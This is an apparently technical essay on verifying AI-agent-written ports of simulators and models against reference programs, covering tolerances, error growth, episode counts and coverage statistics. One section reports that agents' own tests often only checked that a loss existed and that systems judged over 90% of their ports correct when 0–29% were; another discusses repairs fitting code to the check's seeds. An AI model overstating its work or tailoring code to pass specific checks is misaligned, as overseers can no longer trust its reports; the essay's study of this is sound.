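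Testers can also choose a tolerance by measuring harmless differences first. Before each change to the GPU version of FESOM2, Koldunov and colleagues ran it for twenty steps and compared each field with the CPU version. They knew the usual size of the rounding differences, and they found that a real bug produced differences about a thousand times larger. A tolerance anywhere between those two sizes separates rounding differences from bugs like this one, as long as the bug shows up within twenty steps.

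### Errors that grow and errors that add up

In many physical systems, small differences grow over time. If one runner leans slightly further forward than the other, it lands differently and then leans even further.

Suppose the programs first differ by 10⁻⁷, about the size of a 32-bit rounding error, and the difference grows by 10% a step. After n steps it is 10⁻⁷ × 1.1ⁿ, which passes 10⁻³ at step 97. A free-running comparison with a tolerance of 10⁻³ would therefore fail a correct port less than a tenth of the way through a 1,000-step episode.

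Loosening the tolerance hardly helps. A limit ten times larger delays the failure by only 24 steps. Higher precision helps more but not enough:

| First difference | Possible cause | Passes 10⁻³ at step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | rounding in 64 bits | 315 |
| 10⁻⁷ | rounding in 32 bits | 97 |
| 10⁻⁴ | a slightly wrong constant | 25 |

The step at which a port fails can therefore be more informative than the failure itself. If a tester knows that differences grow by about 10% a step, a failure at step 25 points to something much larger than rounding. Eventually the two runners are doing unrelated things, and the difference levels off at the size of their ordinary movements.

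A resynchronised comparison avoids this growth because every step starts from the reference's state, but it can miss errors that add up. Suppose the port moves the runner 5 × 10⁻⁴ too far at every step. Each step's error is within a tolerance of 10⁻³, so the port passes however many steps the harness checks. If the error accumulates linearly, the runner is 0.5 too far forward after 1,000 steps. In a free-running comparison, the error would exceed the tolerance at step 3.

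Whether the error accumulates depends on the quantity. Nothing corrects an error in the runner's forward position, so it accumulates. A joint with a spring and damping might keep only 90% of an existing difference from one step to the next, so the error from the same bias would level off at 0.005.

The harness can catch a steady bias without letting the port run freely if it records the sign of each difference as well as its size. Random errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ mostly cancel, averaging about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ over 1,000 steps, while a steady bias of the same size still averages 5 × 10⁻⁴, about thirty times as much. A harness that records only the largest difference loses this information.

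The FESOM2 port had a real error that short tests missed. The agent set a stabilising constant to 10⁻⁹ instead of the Fortran's 0.1. This made almost no difference at the short time step the team used for quick checks, but the simulated central Arctic became unstable after about 110 days at the normal time step. Koldunov and colleagues now test ports at the normal time step for one to two simulated years.

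### When a tiny difference flips a branch

In the examples so far, differences change gradually, but contact with the ground can make them jump. A simple simulator might reverse a ball's velocity whenever its height is zero or below. Suppose the ball is falling at 2 metres per second, and at one step its height is −0.0000001 metres in the reference and +0.0000001 metres in the port. The reference reverses the velocity and the port does not, so the velocities differ by 4 metres per second. At the next step, 0.01 seconds later, the port's ball bounces too. Ignoring gravity, the velocities agree again, but the heights now differ by 4 centimetres.

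Neither program has a bug. Any tolerance loose enough to accept the 4 metres per second difference would be useless for the rest of the episode. MuJoCo's softer contacts usually make the jump smaller, but a foot can still touch the ground one step earlier in one program than in the other. Resynchronising doesn't fully solve the problem, since rounding within a single step can determine whether contact occurs.

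A tester can compare contacts separately, for example by requiring the same contacts in the same order and allowing each to be one step early or late. The tolerance then applies only to the motion between contacts. Counting how often the port is early and how often it is late would also help, because rounding should produce roughly equal numbers of both, while a port that is always late probably has a mistake in its contact test.

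### HalfCheetah's two tolerances

The May revision of the Karten study gives HalfCheetah's tolerance as 10⁻³. In the March version, 10⁻³ is only the limit at each step for kinematics, the part of the program that works out where the body parts are from the joint angles. Dynamics, the part that works out how forces change the motion, has a separate limit that reaches 1.0 over five substeps. Karten and colleagues explain that errors from Euler integration compound.

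HalfCheetah normally runs five substeps of 0.01 seconds for each action, so the looser limit of 1.0 seems to apply after a single action. A runner moving at 5 metres per second covers only 25 centimetres in that time, so if the limit applies to position, a port whose runner never moved would pass. For a joint turning at 10 radians per second, a difference of 1.0 is 10%, which is more sensible but still far larger than rounding error. The actual differences may have been much smaller than the limit.

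The explanation is also incomplete. Euler integration treats velocity or acceleration as constant during each substep, so the calculated motion drifts away from the true motion. But if both programs use the same method and substep, they make the same error, which cancels out in the comparison, so something else has to differ first. If the first difference comes from 32-bit rounding, it is about 10⁻⁷ and would have to grow about 25-fold in each substep to reach 1.0. A foot hitting the ground might cause that much growth, but ordinary movement wouldn't.

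A translation error could also be the starting difference. The agent might have used a slightly wrong mass, or left out the special way in which MuJoCo's version of Euler integration handles damping in the joints. A few extra runs could help separate these possibilities:

- Run the port in 64 bits, which JAX allows with one setting. Differences caused by rounding should shrink enormously, while a wrong mass would have the same effect as before.
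- Give both programs the same positions, velocities and action, and compare the accelerations before any integration. If these agree closely, the forces and masses are probably right and the integrator is the main suspect.
- Shorten the substep in both programs. Differences between two integration methods should shrink over the same stretch of simulated time, but a wrong force should not.
- Start the runner in mid-air. If the large differences disappear, they come from contact.

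MJX, the version of MuJoCo that Google wrote for JAX, would also be a useful comparison. It is meant to simulate the same physics and, like the port, uses 32-bit numbers. If after five substeps MJX differs from the original MuJoCo by as much as the port does, the port's differences look harmless. The team already had MJX running to compare its speed with the port's.

The May revision reports none of these tests. It says the port passes 136 of 140 automated tests and attributes the four failures to the difference between 32 and 64 bits. This is plausible because all four have tight tolerances, and rerunning them in 64 bits would be an easy check. The revision also describes component tests of the dynamics, such as whether the matrix that represents the body's mass is symmetric. The symmetry test catches some serious mistakes, but it can miss a wrong leg weight because the matrix can still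 be symmetric.

None of this shows that the port is wrong, and policies trained on it passed the transfer test. But a reader who sees only "10⁻³" will think the two programs stay much closer together than the March version requires.

### Comparing the port with a slightly changed original

Climate modellers have had this problem for decades, because they often move their models to new computers. In 1997, Rosinski and Williamson ran the original model twice, changing the starting values by about one rounding error in the second run, and measured how quickly the two runs drifted apart. Under their test, a port passes if its differences from the original start near the size of rounding errors and then grow no faster than the differences between those two runs.

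This replaces a guessed tolerance with a measured one. In the earlier example, the slightly changed original would first differ from the unchanged one by more than 10⁻³ at step 97. A port that does the same is behaving as a correct port should, even though it fails the fixed tolerance, but a port whose difference exceeds 10⁻³ at step 25 needs investigating.

The match won't be perfect, because a port rounds differently at every step, while the changed original is altered only once, at the start. In the worst case, where every step adds a new difference of 10⁻⁷ in the same direction, the port's difference from the original would pass 10⁻³ at step 73. The same test for HalfCheetah would need only a second MuJoCo run with one joint angle changed by 10⁻⁷.

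Once the differences have levelled off, modellers can't use this method to distinguish a correct port from a wrong one, since both may be equally far from the original. They then have to compare the statistics of many runs, as in the ensemble consistency test that Baker and colleagues introduced in 2015. The tester runs the original many times with tiny changes to the starting values and checks whether the port's results would be unusual among those runs.

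*Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes the use of this test on the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate model. Requiring bit-identical output is not useful for that model, because legitimate improvements also change the bits. The test helped verify the model's move from the Yellowstone supercomputer to its successor, Cheyenne. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), climate scientists increasingly use this kind of test. Without one, experts may have to judge by eye whether a difference matters.

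The usual version of the test reduces each run to global averages of its variables and then to 50 scores that capture most of the variation between runs. *HECT* (2020) points out that this discards a lot of information. A port that makes the north too warm and the south too cold by the same amount can still have the right global average, and a test that uses only the last time step ignores everything before it. *HECT* instead trains a classifier to tell the port's output from the original's. If the classifier does better than chance, the outputs differ systematically.

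Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, applied the idea to a JAX version of the Community Land Model, which simulates soil, water, plants and crops. They ran the Fortran original ten extra times, changing the starting soil temperature each time by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, close to the smallest change a 64-bit number can record at such temperatures. They then compared every pair of these runs, 45 in all, and used the median difference as the standard of comparison.

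They then compared the port with the original on 32 variables every six hours over five simulated years. The port's errors were generally below the median difference between pairs of original runs, which is a demanding standard because half of those pairs differ by more. The length of the simulation also matters because the model updates some quantities only once a year, and a short test would never use the new values.

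Yuan and colleagues add that, during development, any error in the port pushed the differences well above the yardstick. This is encouraging, but they could only have observed it for the errors they found.

Koldunov and colleagues accepted the C version of the ocean model because its long-term results were close to the Fortran version's. Sea-surface temperatures averaged over five years differed by 0.006 °C (root mean square), and the deep ocean showed no drift. The largest discrepancy was in sea-ice speed, where the correlation was only about 0.92.

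Rounding alone does not seem to explain the correlation of 0.92. The GPU version differs from the C version only in rounding, and after a year its ice velocities had a correlation of 0.9998 with the C version and 0.92 with the Fortran. Rounding differences therefore barely changed the ice velocity even with a year to grow, which suggests that the C and Fortran programs differ in their ice code or in how they save their output. Koldunov and colleagues count the gap as part of the uncertainty that came with the change of language, but a few slightly changed runs of the Fortran would show whether it is larger than it should be.

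### When exact agreement is possible after all

Some floating-point ports can match the original exactly if they copy its arithmetic closely enough. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translated parts of 15 scientific programs from Fortran to Python, in fields from ice sheets to nuclear data. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed rules for translating each kind of Fortran expression, and an ordinary program applied them. A harness ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the results bit by bit. When the results differed, the model revised the rules.

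The translated code covered about 105,000 lines and 17 benchmarks. All of the about 324 million values compared were identical, with between 1,299 and 141 million values per benchmark.

The exact match depended on small details of arithmetic. The Fortran compiler turns x² into x·x, while Python's power operator may call a library function that rounds differently. Under the rules, the Python code therefore writes out the multiplication, and for other whole-number powers it multiplies in the same order as the compiler does. The match holds for the compiler, libraries, settings and processors that the team recorded, and Dai and colleagues say that any change to these would require new tests. A GPU version that adds numbers in a different order would lose the exact match.

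The team also had Opus 5.5 translate the same code directly, with feedback from the bitwise comparison and no limit on repairs. The translation matched the original exactly on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. On two others, seven calls to individual routines failed. Six of these failures arose in reproducing a library that calculates mathematical functions for several numbers at once, and nobody has diagnosed the seventh. In one case, a fourth power was off by 18 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Almost any tolerance would accept an error that small, which is appropriate for most purposes.

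In the other two benchmarks, the original Fortran programs read parts of memory before storing anything there, so their results could depend on whatever the memory already contained. Direct translation never showed whether the port agreed with the original. ForTress matched the originals on every test only after the team set the memory to zero in both versions for the affected tests.

Some translation mistakes have much larger effects. Fortran's function for rounding to a whole number rounds halves away from zero, while the obvious Python replacement rounds them to the nearest even number. Both round 1.5 to 2, but Fortran rounds 2.5 to 3 and Python rounds it to 2. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials, overlooking this difference changed the calculated electric dipole from −4 to 4 in all three directions.

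A tighter tolerance wouldn't have helped find this error, because the two functions agree exactly on most inputs and differ by a whole unit on certain halfway values. The comparison has to include one of those values to find it.

### Passing one layer and failing the next

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Converted, Not Equivalent*, measured how often ports that pass one kind of comparison fail a stricter one. They had each of eight AI systems convert 45 language-model training programs from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, to JAX. The programs covered 15 families of models and three training methods: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Five runs did not finish, leaving 355 attempts.

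An evaluator that the systems could not see checked each port in three stages:

1. The interface stage checked whether the port would start, and whether its parameters and input data had the same structure as the original's.
2. The numeric stage compared outputs, losses (the scores that training tries to reduce) and gradients, which say how training should change each parameter.
3. The behavioural stage ran a few steps of training with fixed seeds and compared the results.

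The absolute and relative tolerances were both 0.02 for the 16-bit format fp16 and 0.04 for bf16, which keeps fewer digits. The evaluator also calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other, and required at least 0.995 for fp16 and 0.99 for bf16. A gradient twice as large as it should be would pass the cosine check, so the absolute and relative tolerances are still necessary.

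Converting the published percentages back into numbers of programs gives the following results on the first attempt:

| System | Passed interface | Also passed numeric | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 41 of 45 | 18 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 in the team's own agent | 38 of 45 | 15 | 13 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 36 of 45 | 12 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 24 of 45 | 0 | 0 |
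| All eight systems | 254 | 78 | 59 |

More than two thirds of the ports that passed the interface stage failed the numeric one. Most of these failures had little to do with the tolerance chosen. Many ports crashed, for example because they passed a JAX array to a PyTorch function. Others returned the wrong quantity. For one program, the original returned a loss of 12.49 for the model's output and a separate loss of 0.245 for the training method, but the port returned 0.245 for both.

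The systems were bad at noticing this themselves. All eight judged that more than 90% of their ports were correct, when the real figures ranged from 0% to 29%. Their own tests often checked only that a loss existed and was a finite number. (Newer models would probably do better.)

Gradients need their own comparison because they can be wrong even when the outputs are right. After their port matched the Fortran's outputs, Lahlou and colleagues still had to fix 48 bugs to get correct gradients. Seventeen of these arose because JAX calculates both branches of a condition, and a division by zero in the unused branch can make the gradient wrong without changing the output.

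Of the 78 ports whose outputs, losses and gradients agreed within tolerance at the numeric stage, 19 failed the behavioural stage. They behaved differently from the original after a few training steps or when generating text. Some generated values were more than 10,000 apart, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Each training step changes the parameters used in the next, so a correct port could also drift outside the tolerance. Song and colleagues checked that each original program gave stable results with a fixed seed, but this doesn't show how much a rounding-sized change would alter those results. Rerunning each original with such a change would give the behavioural stage the same kind of baseline that the climate modellers use.

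## How many episodes, and which ones

Even a bit-for-bit comparison can miss a bug if none of its episodes reaches the faulty code. Karten and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each port. How strongly a run without mismatches supports a port depends partly on the number of episodes and partly on where they came from.

### What a clean run establishes

Let p be the probability that a new episode contains a divergence. If the episodes are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention is to reject any value that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

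(1 − p)^N = 0.05,

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For N = 100 it comes to 2.95%. So 100 clean episodes show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 100 new episodes would diverge. For larger N the limit is very nearly 3/N. A tester who wants a limit of 1% needs 299 clean episodes, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

The 95% means that a port with p above the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a passing port is below the limit, because that also depends on which ports the agent tends to write. If an agent only wrote ports with p = 4%, about 1.7% of them would pass 100 episodes, and all of those would be over the limit.

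The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent, and this assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that 3% of Pokémon teams include a move that the port gets wrong, and that any battle with such a team diverges. If a harness draws a new team for each of 100 battles, the port has about a 5% chance of passing. If the harness draws only ten teams and uses each for ten battles, the chance rises to 74%, because the 100 battles cover only ten teams.

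Seeds can be related too, because a simple generator like Pokémon Showdown's turns neighbouring seeds into related states. At the tenth draw, for example, the states from seeds 1 and 2 differ by the same amount as those from seeds 2 and 3 (apart from wrapping round at the top of the range). Seeds 1 to 100 are therefore not a random sample. This probably does little harm in practice, but drawing the seeds at random from the whole range is just as easy.

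The new episodes must also have the same starting positions, way of choosing actions and maximum length as the old ones. If the harness stops every episode after 500 steps, the limit does not cover what happens from step 501 onward.

Finally, the tester has to freeze the code before drawing the seeds. If an agent has repaired a port until a particular 100 seeds pass, they pass because of the repairs, and the 2.95% limit no longer follows. The algorithm Karten and colleagues published runs 100 episodes, has the agent repair any failures, then runs 100 episodes again. It doesn't specify whether the second 100 use new seeds. If they reuse the old seeds, the study gives no limit on p.

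### Why compared steps don't count separately

The steps of one episode are not independent tests, so N in the formula should not be the number of steps. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 100 episodes contain 100,000 compared steps. Using N = 100,000 would wrongly lower the limit from 2.95% to 0.003%, a factor of about a thousand.

Suppose 1% of Pokémon battles include an ability that the port gets wrong on every turn, and that battles last 50 turns. A hundred battles contain 5,000 turns. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the ability, in which case all 5,000 turns match. A tester who counted turns would conclude that at most 0.06% of turns are wrong, when the real figure is 1%. If errors occurred independently on each turn, the chance of 5,000 matches would be about 10⁻²².

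Many steps also repeat earlier ones. While the ball in Pong crosses the screen, the program adds the same velocity to its position each frame, so the tester learns almost nothing new after the first of these frames. The interesting code runs when the ball hits a paddle or somebody scores.

Long episodes are still useful, because they reach later parts of a game and give hidden errors time to show up. But with a fixed total number of steps, longer episodes mean fewer of them. In Pokémon, each battle can bring new teams, so running many battles is probably better. In a long adventure game, a thousand short episodes might all end before the player leaves the first town.

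### The reasons for choosing 100

Karten and colleagues argue that 100 episodes are enough because they cover all the primary game mechanics, because PokeJAX showed no new class of bug after episode 47, and because an exact comparison at every step is stronger than a statistical one.

Exact comparison lets a tester learn more from each episode, as the port with the wrong hit chance showed, but only about the code that the episode runs. If a move never comes up in the 100 battles, comparing every bit of every turn doesn't test it.

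Whether the episodes covered the primary mechanics depends on what counts as primary. PokeJAX includes 2,834 species of Pokémon and 1,370 moves. With the usual two teams of six, a battle can include at most 12 species, so 100 battles can include at most 1,200, and at least 1,634 species never appeared. For most of those species, this hardly matters, because species differ mainly in numbers stored in a table, and a tester can compare the port's table directly with the original's.

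Moves are more of a worry because many have rules of their own. Suppose that each battle uses 20 different moves and that all moves are equally likely. After 100 battles, about 315 of the 1,370 moves would still be unused. Some moves are far more popular than others, so the real number is probably higher. (PokeJAX also has 1,890 component tests, so a move that never came up in a battle may well have a test of its own.)

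The observation about episode 47 is weaker than it sounds, since it means only that the next 53 episodes revealed no new class of bug. Even if those episodes were independent and the code was frozen, by the formula a new class could still appear in up to 5.5% of episodes, or one in 18. The observation also depends on how someone sorted the bugs. If two unrelated errors both go under "damage calculation", the second doesn't count as a new class. Finally, the observation comes from one port, while the number 100 applies to all five.

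Karten and colleagues also report line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run at least once. It ranges from 53% for PokeJAX to 98% for the Game Boy emulator, with 73% for Pong, 77% for the card game and 96% for HalfCheetah. These figures are for the whole test suite, including the component tests, so they don't show how much of the code the 100 episodes ran. Low coverage isn't always a problem, because the untested lines may only draw to the screen.

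The coverage figure for PokeJAX applies to very little of the program. The coverage tool could follow only 1,097 statements of the 55,629-line port, because JAX compiles the rest into a form the tool can't trace. The same table lists five of the 95 PokeJAX tests as failing. A note explains the failures in Pong and HalfCheetah but not those in PokeJAX.

In a JAX port, even 100% line coverage would mean less than usual. The agent's Pong code calculates the ball's velocity both with and without a bounce, then keeps whichever applies. That line runs on every frame, so it counts as covered even if the ball never touches a wall. Branch coverage, which checks whether the tests took both sides of each decision, would normally expose this gap, but it can't here because the port has no branch there. Measuring coverage of the original program is more informative, because the C version of Pong and the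 TypeScript version of Pokémon skip code they don't need.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their study includes no branch coverage measurements for either program and that 100 episodes may undertest rare events. They leave larger numbers of episodes to future work.

### A port that matched 2.4 million battles, minus 80

The Pokémon port can usefully be compared with another port of the same reference, Pokémon Showdown. In January 2026, Christopher Chedeau described on the blog vjeux how he used Claude Code to port it from JavaScript to Rust. The work took four weeks and some 5,000 commits, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. Chedeau had never written Rust before and wrote none of the code.

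Chedeau's harness generated battles from numbered seeds and ran each one in both programs with the same random sequence. The agent fixed the divergences in 100 battles, then in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and then worked through the first 2.4 million. Over three weeks it fixed hundreds of issues, about one every 20 minutes. Chedeau noticed that the issues got smaller as the batches grew, but new ones kept appearing. When he wrote the post, 80 of the 2.4 million battles still diverged. No later count seems to be public.

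Eighty in 2.4 million is 1 in 30,000. A port with that rate would almost always pass a short comparison:

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on p | Chance that a port with p = 1 in 30,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 96.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 72% |
| 90,000 | 0.0033% | 5% |

The tester needs about 90,000 battles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one divergence. Passing 100 battles is therefore nearly useless for distinguishing a port like this from a perfect one, because the imperfect port would also pass 99.7% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should still think them almost equally likely afterwards.

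The rate of 1 in 30,000 is probably too low, because the agent had already repaired divergences in the same seeds used to measure it. Some repairs fixed general mistakes and so helped new battles just as much, but others may have helped only the battles that prompted them. Running 100,000 new seeds would test this. If the rate held, they would produce about three divergences, while thirty would mean that the repaired seeds had understated the rate tenfold.

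The rate doesn't carry over to PokeJAX either. A different agent wrote that port in a different language, with thousands of component tests, and the battles may have been quite different. PokeJAX could be much better or much worse than Chedeau's port, since its 100 clean battles are consistent with any rate from zero to nearly 900 times Chedeau's.

One lesson that does carry over is that a large set of Pokémon rules contains bugs that appear only over thousands of battles. A standard of 100 episodes would have let Chedeau stop after the first batch.

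Running more battles would have taken little time. Karten and colleagues measured the original server at 21,000 steps per second. At 50 steps per battle, it could run 90,000 battles in under four minutes, not counting the time needed for the port and the comparison. The same number of HalfCheetah episodes would take the original simulator about half an hour.

Such rare divergences may not matter for training, though even one would disprove the claim that the two programs always agree. At a rate of 1 in 30,000, about 33 in a million training battles would go differently, and a policy is unlikely to learn much from those unless the bug produces a large reward.

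### Estimating what has not come up yet

A tester can count how often each kind of event occurred in a batch of episodes to judge whether the batch missed any kinds. If many kinds occurred exactly once, there are probably others that didn't occur at all.

Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and the path the input takes through the code corresponds to the animal's species.

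Suppose that a kind of event has probability q in each test. The probability that it turns up exactly once in n tests is nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1). The probability that it stays hidden for n tests and then turns up in the next one is q(1 − q)^n, which is slightly smaller. Adding up over all kinds of event gives a simple rule, the Good–Turing estimator:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ (number of kinds that turned up exactly once) / n.

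On average it errs a little on the high side.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had each been taken by exactly one input. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about one in 142,000 that the next input would take a new path, or one new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes.

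The time since the last discovery would have been misleading at both points. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, although new paths were still coming quickly. At 24 hours it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become much rarer. Böhme found that an estimate based on the last discovery could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. "No new class of bug after episode 47" is also based on the last discovery. The number of classes that appeared in exactly one episode would have been more useful, but Karten and colleagues don't give it.

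The rule also helps to predict how often a port will still diverge after a round of repairs. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 battles on a frozen port and 42 of them diverge. One bug accounts for 25 of these, another for 9, and eight more bugs for one each. The agent then fixes all ten bugs correctly, and the same 1,000 battles now pass. A tester who treated them as new battles would report an upper limit of 0.3% on the divergence rate, but the Good–Turing estimate is that 8 / 1,000, or 0.8%, of new battles will contain a bug that the first run did not reveal.

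Even this may be too low, because a free-running comparison stops at the first divergence. The 25 battles that stopped at the most common bug might have shown other bugs later on. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that bugs hidden behind an undiscovered bug can't affect more people than that bug does, so the estimate already allows for them. But they claim this only for the program as it stands. Once the agent fixes the bug, the tester has to rerun those battles and count again.

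Their title refers to an upper bound, but the estimate is one only on average. In one of their simulations, a program has 20 equally common bugs and the tester encounters bugs 25 times. The estimated chance that the next encounter involves an unseen bug averages 29.3%, and the true chance averages 27.7%. However, the estimate is at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulated tests. With 100 encounters, this rises to 89%. A tester who needs 95% confidence has to add a margin to the estimate.

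When no episode diverges, no bug has turned up exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new bug is zero, which is not credible after only 100 episodes. *STADS* and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) address this by counting ordinary behaviours instead of bugs. If the categories of behaviour are fine enough, only a test that does something new can expose a bug that earlier tests missed, so the chance of new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug.

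For the Pokémon port, the tester could count the moves that appear in exactly one of the 100 battles. In the earlier example, with 20 equally likely moves per battle, there would be about 466 of them. Because a battle contains many moves, dividing by 100 gives an expected number rather than a probability. On average, each new battle would contain between four and five moves that the test had never used. The number would be lower in real play, where some moves are more popular than others. A tester could work out the actual figure from logs of the 100 battles in a few minutes, and it would be much better evidence of coverage than the claim that the battles included all the primary mechanics.

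Moves are rather coarse categories, since a bug may appear only when a certain move, ability and weather occur together. Finer categories would catch more such cases, but if they are fine enough, every battle is unique and the estimate is always 100%.

### Who chooses the actions

These limits and estimates apply only to episodes generated the same way as the tested ones. Böhme likewise cautions that a fuzzer's statistics cover only the inputs it can generate. For an environment, the contents of the episodes depend largely on who chooses the actions.

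Suppose a game has four buttons, and the player leaves the first room by pressing "right" ten times in a row. Random play gets out in fewer than one in a thousand episodes of 1,000 steps, while a trained policy gets out every time. If the port has a bug in the second room, a test of 100 random episodes will miss it more than 90% of the time, but the trained policy will run into it in every episode. The limit of 2.95% is correct for random play but doesn't apply to the trained policy.

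HalfCheetah has the same problem in a milder form. Random forces on the joints mostly make the runner twitch near its starting point, while a good policy makes it gallop. If the port mishandles a foot hitting the ground at high speed, random actions will rarely reveal the error.

Episodes played by a trained policy also leave some code untested. A good Pokémon player doesn't waste turns on moves that can't work, so the code for failed moves may hardly run. A policy at the start of training chooses more or less at random, so it does try those moves. The port has to be right for policies at every stage of training.

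Training can make a rare bug common, because it steers the policy towards reward. If a bug in the port awards points by mistake, a policy that triggers it once in 10,000 episodes at first may trigger it in every episode by the end of training.

The rollout comparison in the Karten study used scripted actions. Karten and colleagues recognise that a learned policy may visit substantially different states, which is one of their reasons for adding the policy transfer test. The scripts are also not a random sample from a larger collection, so 100 clean episodes give a limit only for new seeds with the same scripts. Chedeau's battles came from a random generator, so his count applies to all battles that generator would produce, although few people would want to train a policy that plays like the generator.

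A limit on the rate of divergence under one policy for choosing actions carries over to another if no episode is more than c times as likely under the new policy as under the tested one. The new rate is then at most c times the old one. But the ratios for each step multiply, so c can grow quickly with the length of the episode. Suppose the tested policy picks evenly among four actions and the new policy always picks the same one in a given situation. Each step contributes a factor of 4, so c is 4¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps. Even if the new policy is never more than 1.1 times as likely as the tested one to choose an action, c can reach almost 14,000 after 100 steps.

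The tester has to run the policies that matter, with many episodes for each. Random actions, scripts and policies saved at several points during training would make a reasonable mixture. A hundred clean episodes from each of three policies give a limit of 2.95% for each policy, while a hundred split among the three give a limit of about 8.7% for each.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about released software. The same formula can give the same estimate for a fuzzer and a group of beta testers, but the fuzzer's estimate is the chance that its next input finds something new, while the testers' estimate is the chance that the next user does. The fuzzer may often trigger a bug in an obscure menu that users almost never encounter.

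### What no number of episodes can settle

Computer scientists have studied whether a finite number of well-chosen action sequences could prove two programs equal. They have done this for finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and move from one to another with each input. An environment fits this description if its random draws count as part of the input. The tester knows the reference completely but sees only the port's outputs.

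Edward Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a black box without some assumption about it. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a port that matches the reference for the first N inputs and differs after that would pass every test.

Moore's example was a machine that works like a combination lock. It gives the same response to every input until somebody enters the right code. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and even after 999,999 of them have failed, the last one could still work.

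The situation changes if the tester knows a maximum for the number of states in the port. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a method, which Chow published in 1978, for constructing a complete set of tests in this case. If the port passes, it agrees with the reference on every input sequence of any length. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, who extend the method to other kinds of machine, describe the original version. Each test has three parts:

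- a sequence that brings the reference to a chosen state, with at least one such sequence for every state it can reach;
- up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, where k is the largest number of extra states that the port might have;
- a sequence that distinguishes the state where the reference should now be from some other state.

The example is a machine that reads the letters a and b and accepts a word if its second-to-last letter is a. It needs four states because it has to remember the last two letters. The empty word, a, aa and ab reach the four states. To tell the states apart, the tester checks whether the machine accepts now and whether it accepts after one more a.

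If the port has at most four states, k is 0 and the middle part is empty, a or b. The combinations give 14 different words, none longer than four letters. Two of them are abb and abba, both of which the machine should reject. If it correctly rejects abb but accepts abba, then abb led to the wrong state. Testing these 14 words is enough to establish how the machine behaves on infinitely many others.

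The middle part makes the number of episodes grow quickly with k. With two letters, there are 3 possible middles for k = 0, 4,095 for k = 10 and over four million for k = 20. With the eight buttons of a Game Boy, there are almost ten billion for k = 10.

For a port, k is rarely small. Vaandrager and Melse point out that one extra true-or-false variable can double the number of states. If the reference has 1,000 states and the port adds one flag, k could be 1,000, and with two possible inputs the number of middles would have about 300 digits. Real programs have far more than 1,000 states. The Game Boy's main memory alone holds 65,536 bits, so it has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible contents, and a tester couldn't visit all the reachable ones even once.

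Vaandrager and Melse therefore drop the limit on the number of states and assume instead that the tester can reach any state of the port by running an input sequence from a given list, followed by at most k more inputs. The sequences on the list usually reach every state of the reference. The number of extra states such a port can have grows exponentially with k. They prove that several established methods, including Chow's, already give complete tests for this much larger class of machines.

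The assumption is reasonable for many translation errors, such as a flag that the port sets wrongly as soon as a Pokémon falls asleep. It fails for errors that resemble Moore's lock, such as Bun's reduced limit on file names, where the program reaches the faulty state only after storing more than 270,000 names.

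## Using divergences to repair the port, and the risk of fitting the code to the check

When the port diverges from the original program, the tester usually reports the divergence to the agent that wrote the port. The agent looks for the cause, changes the code and tries again, often for many rounds. Most agent-written ports become good this way. But each round also fits the code to the episodes in the check, so a pass on those episodes is weaker evidence that the port is correct than a pass on new ones.

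### From one wrong pixel to a repair

Karten and colleagues print a sample of the report that their agent receives, for the Game Boy emulator. In frames 0 to 846 the port and the reference draw the same picture. In frame 847, one pixel on line 91 has the hexadecimal value 1C in the port and 9C in the reference, a difference of a single bit. The repair then goes through five steps:

1. The harness stops at the first divergence and records the step and the two values.
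2. It captures the last matching state. In the sample this includes the address of the next instruction, a few display registers and the fact that the player pressed no button.
3. The agent diagnoses the cause. Karten and colleagues suggest that it start with the instruction at the captured address, then compare the memory writes behind line 91.
4. The agent fixes the code and adds a component test, or a test of several modules together, that would have caught the mistake.
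5. The harness reruns the smaller tests and then the episodes.

The captured state can still leave thousands of instructions to search. Its line counter is at 144, so the Game Boy had just finished drawing a frame. About 46,000 clock cycles pass before the display reaches line 91 of the next frame, and each instruction takes between 4 and 24 cycles. The processor can therefore run up to about 11,500 instructions in that time, starting with the one at the captured address.

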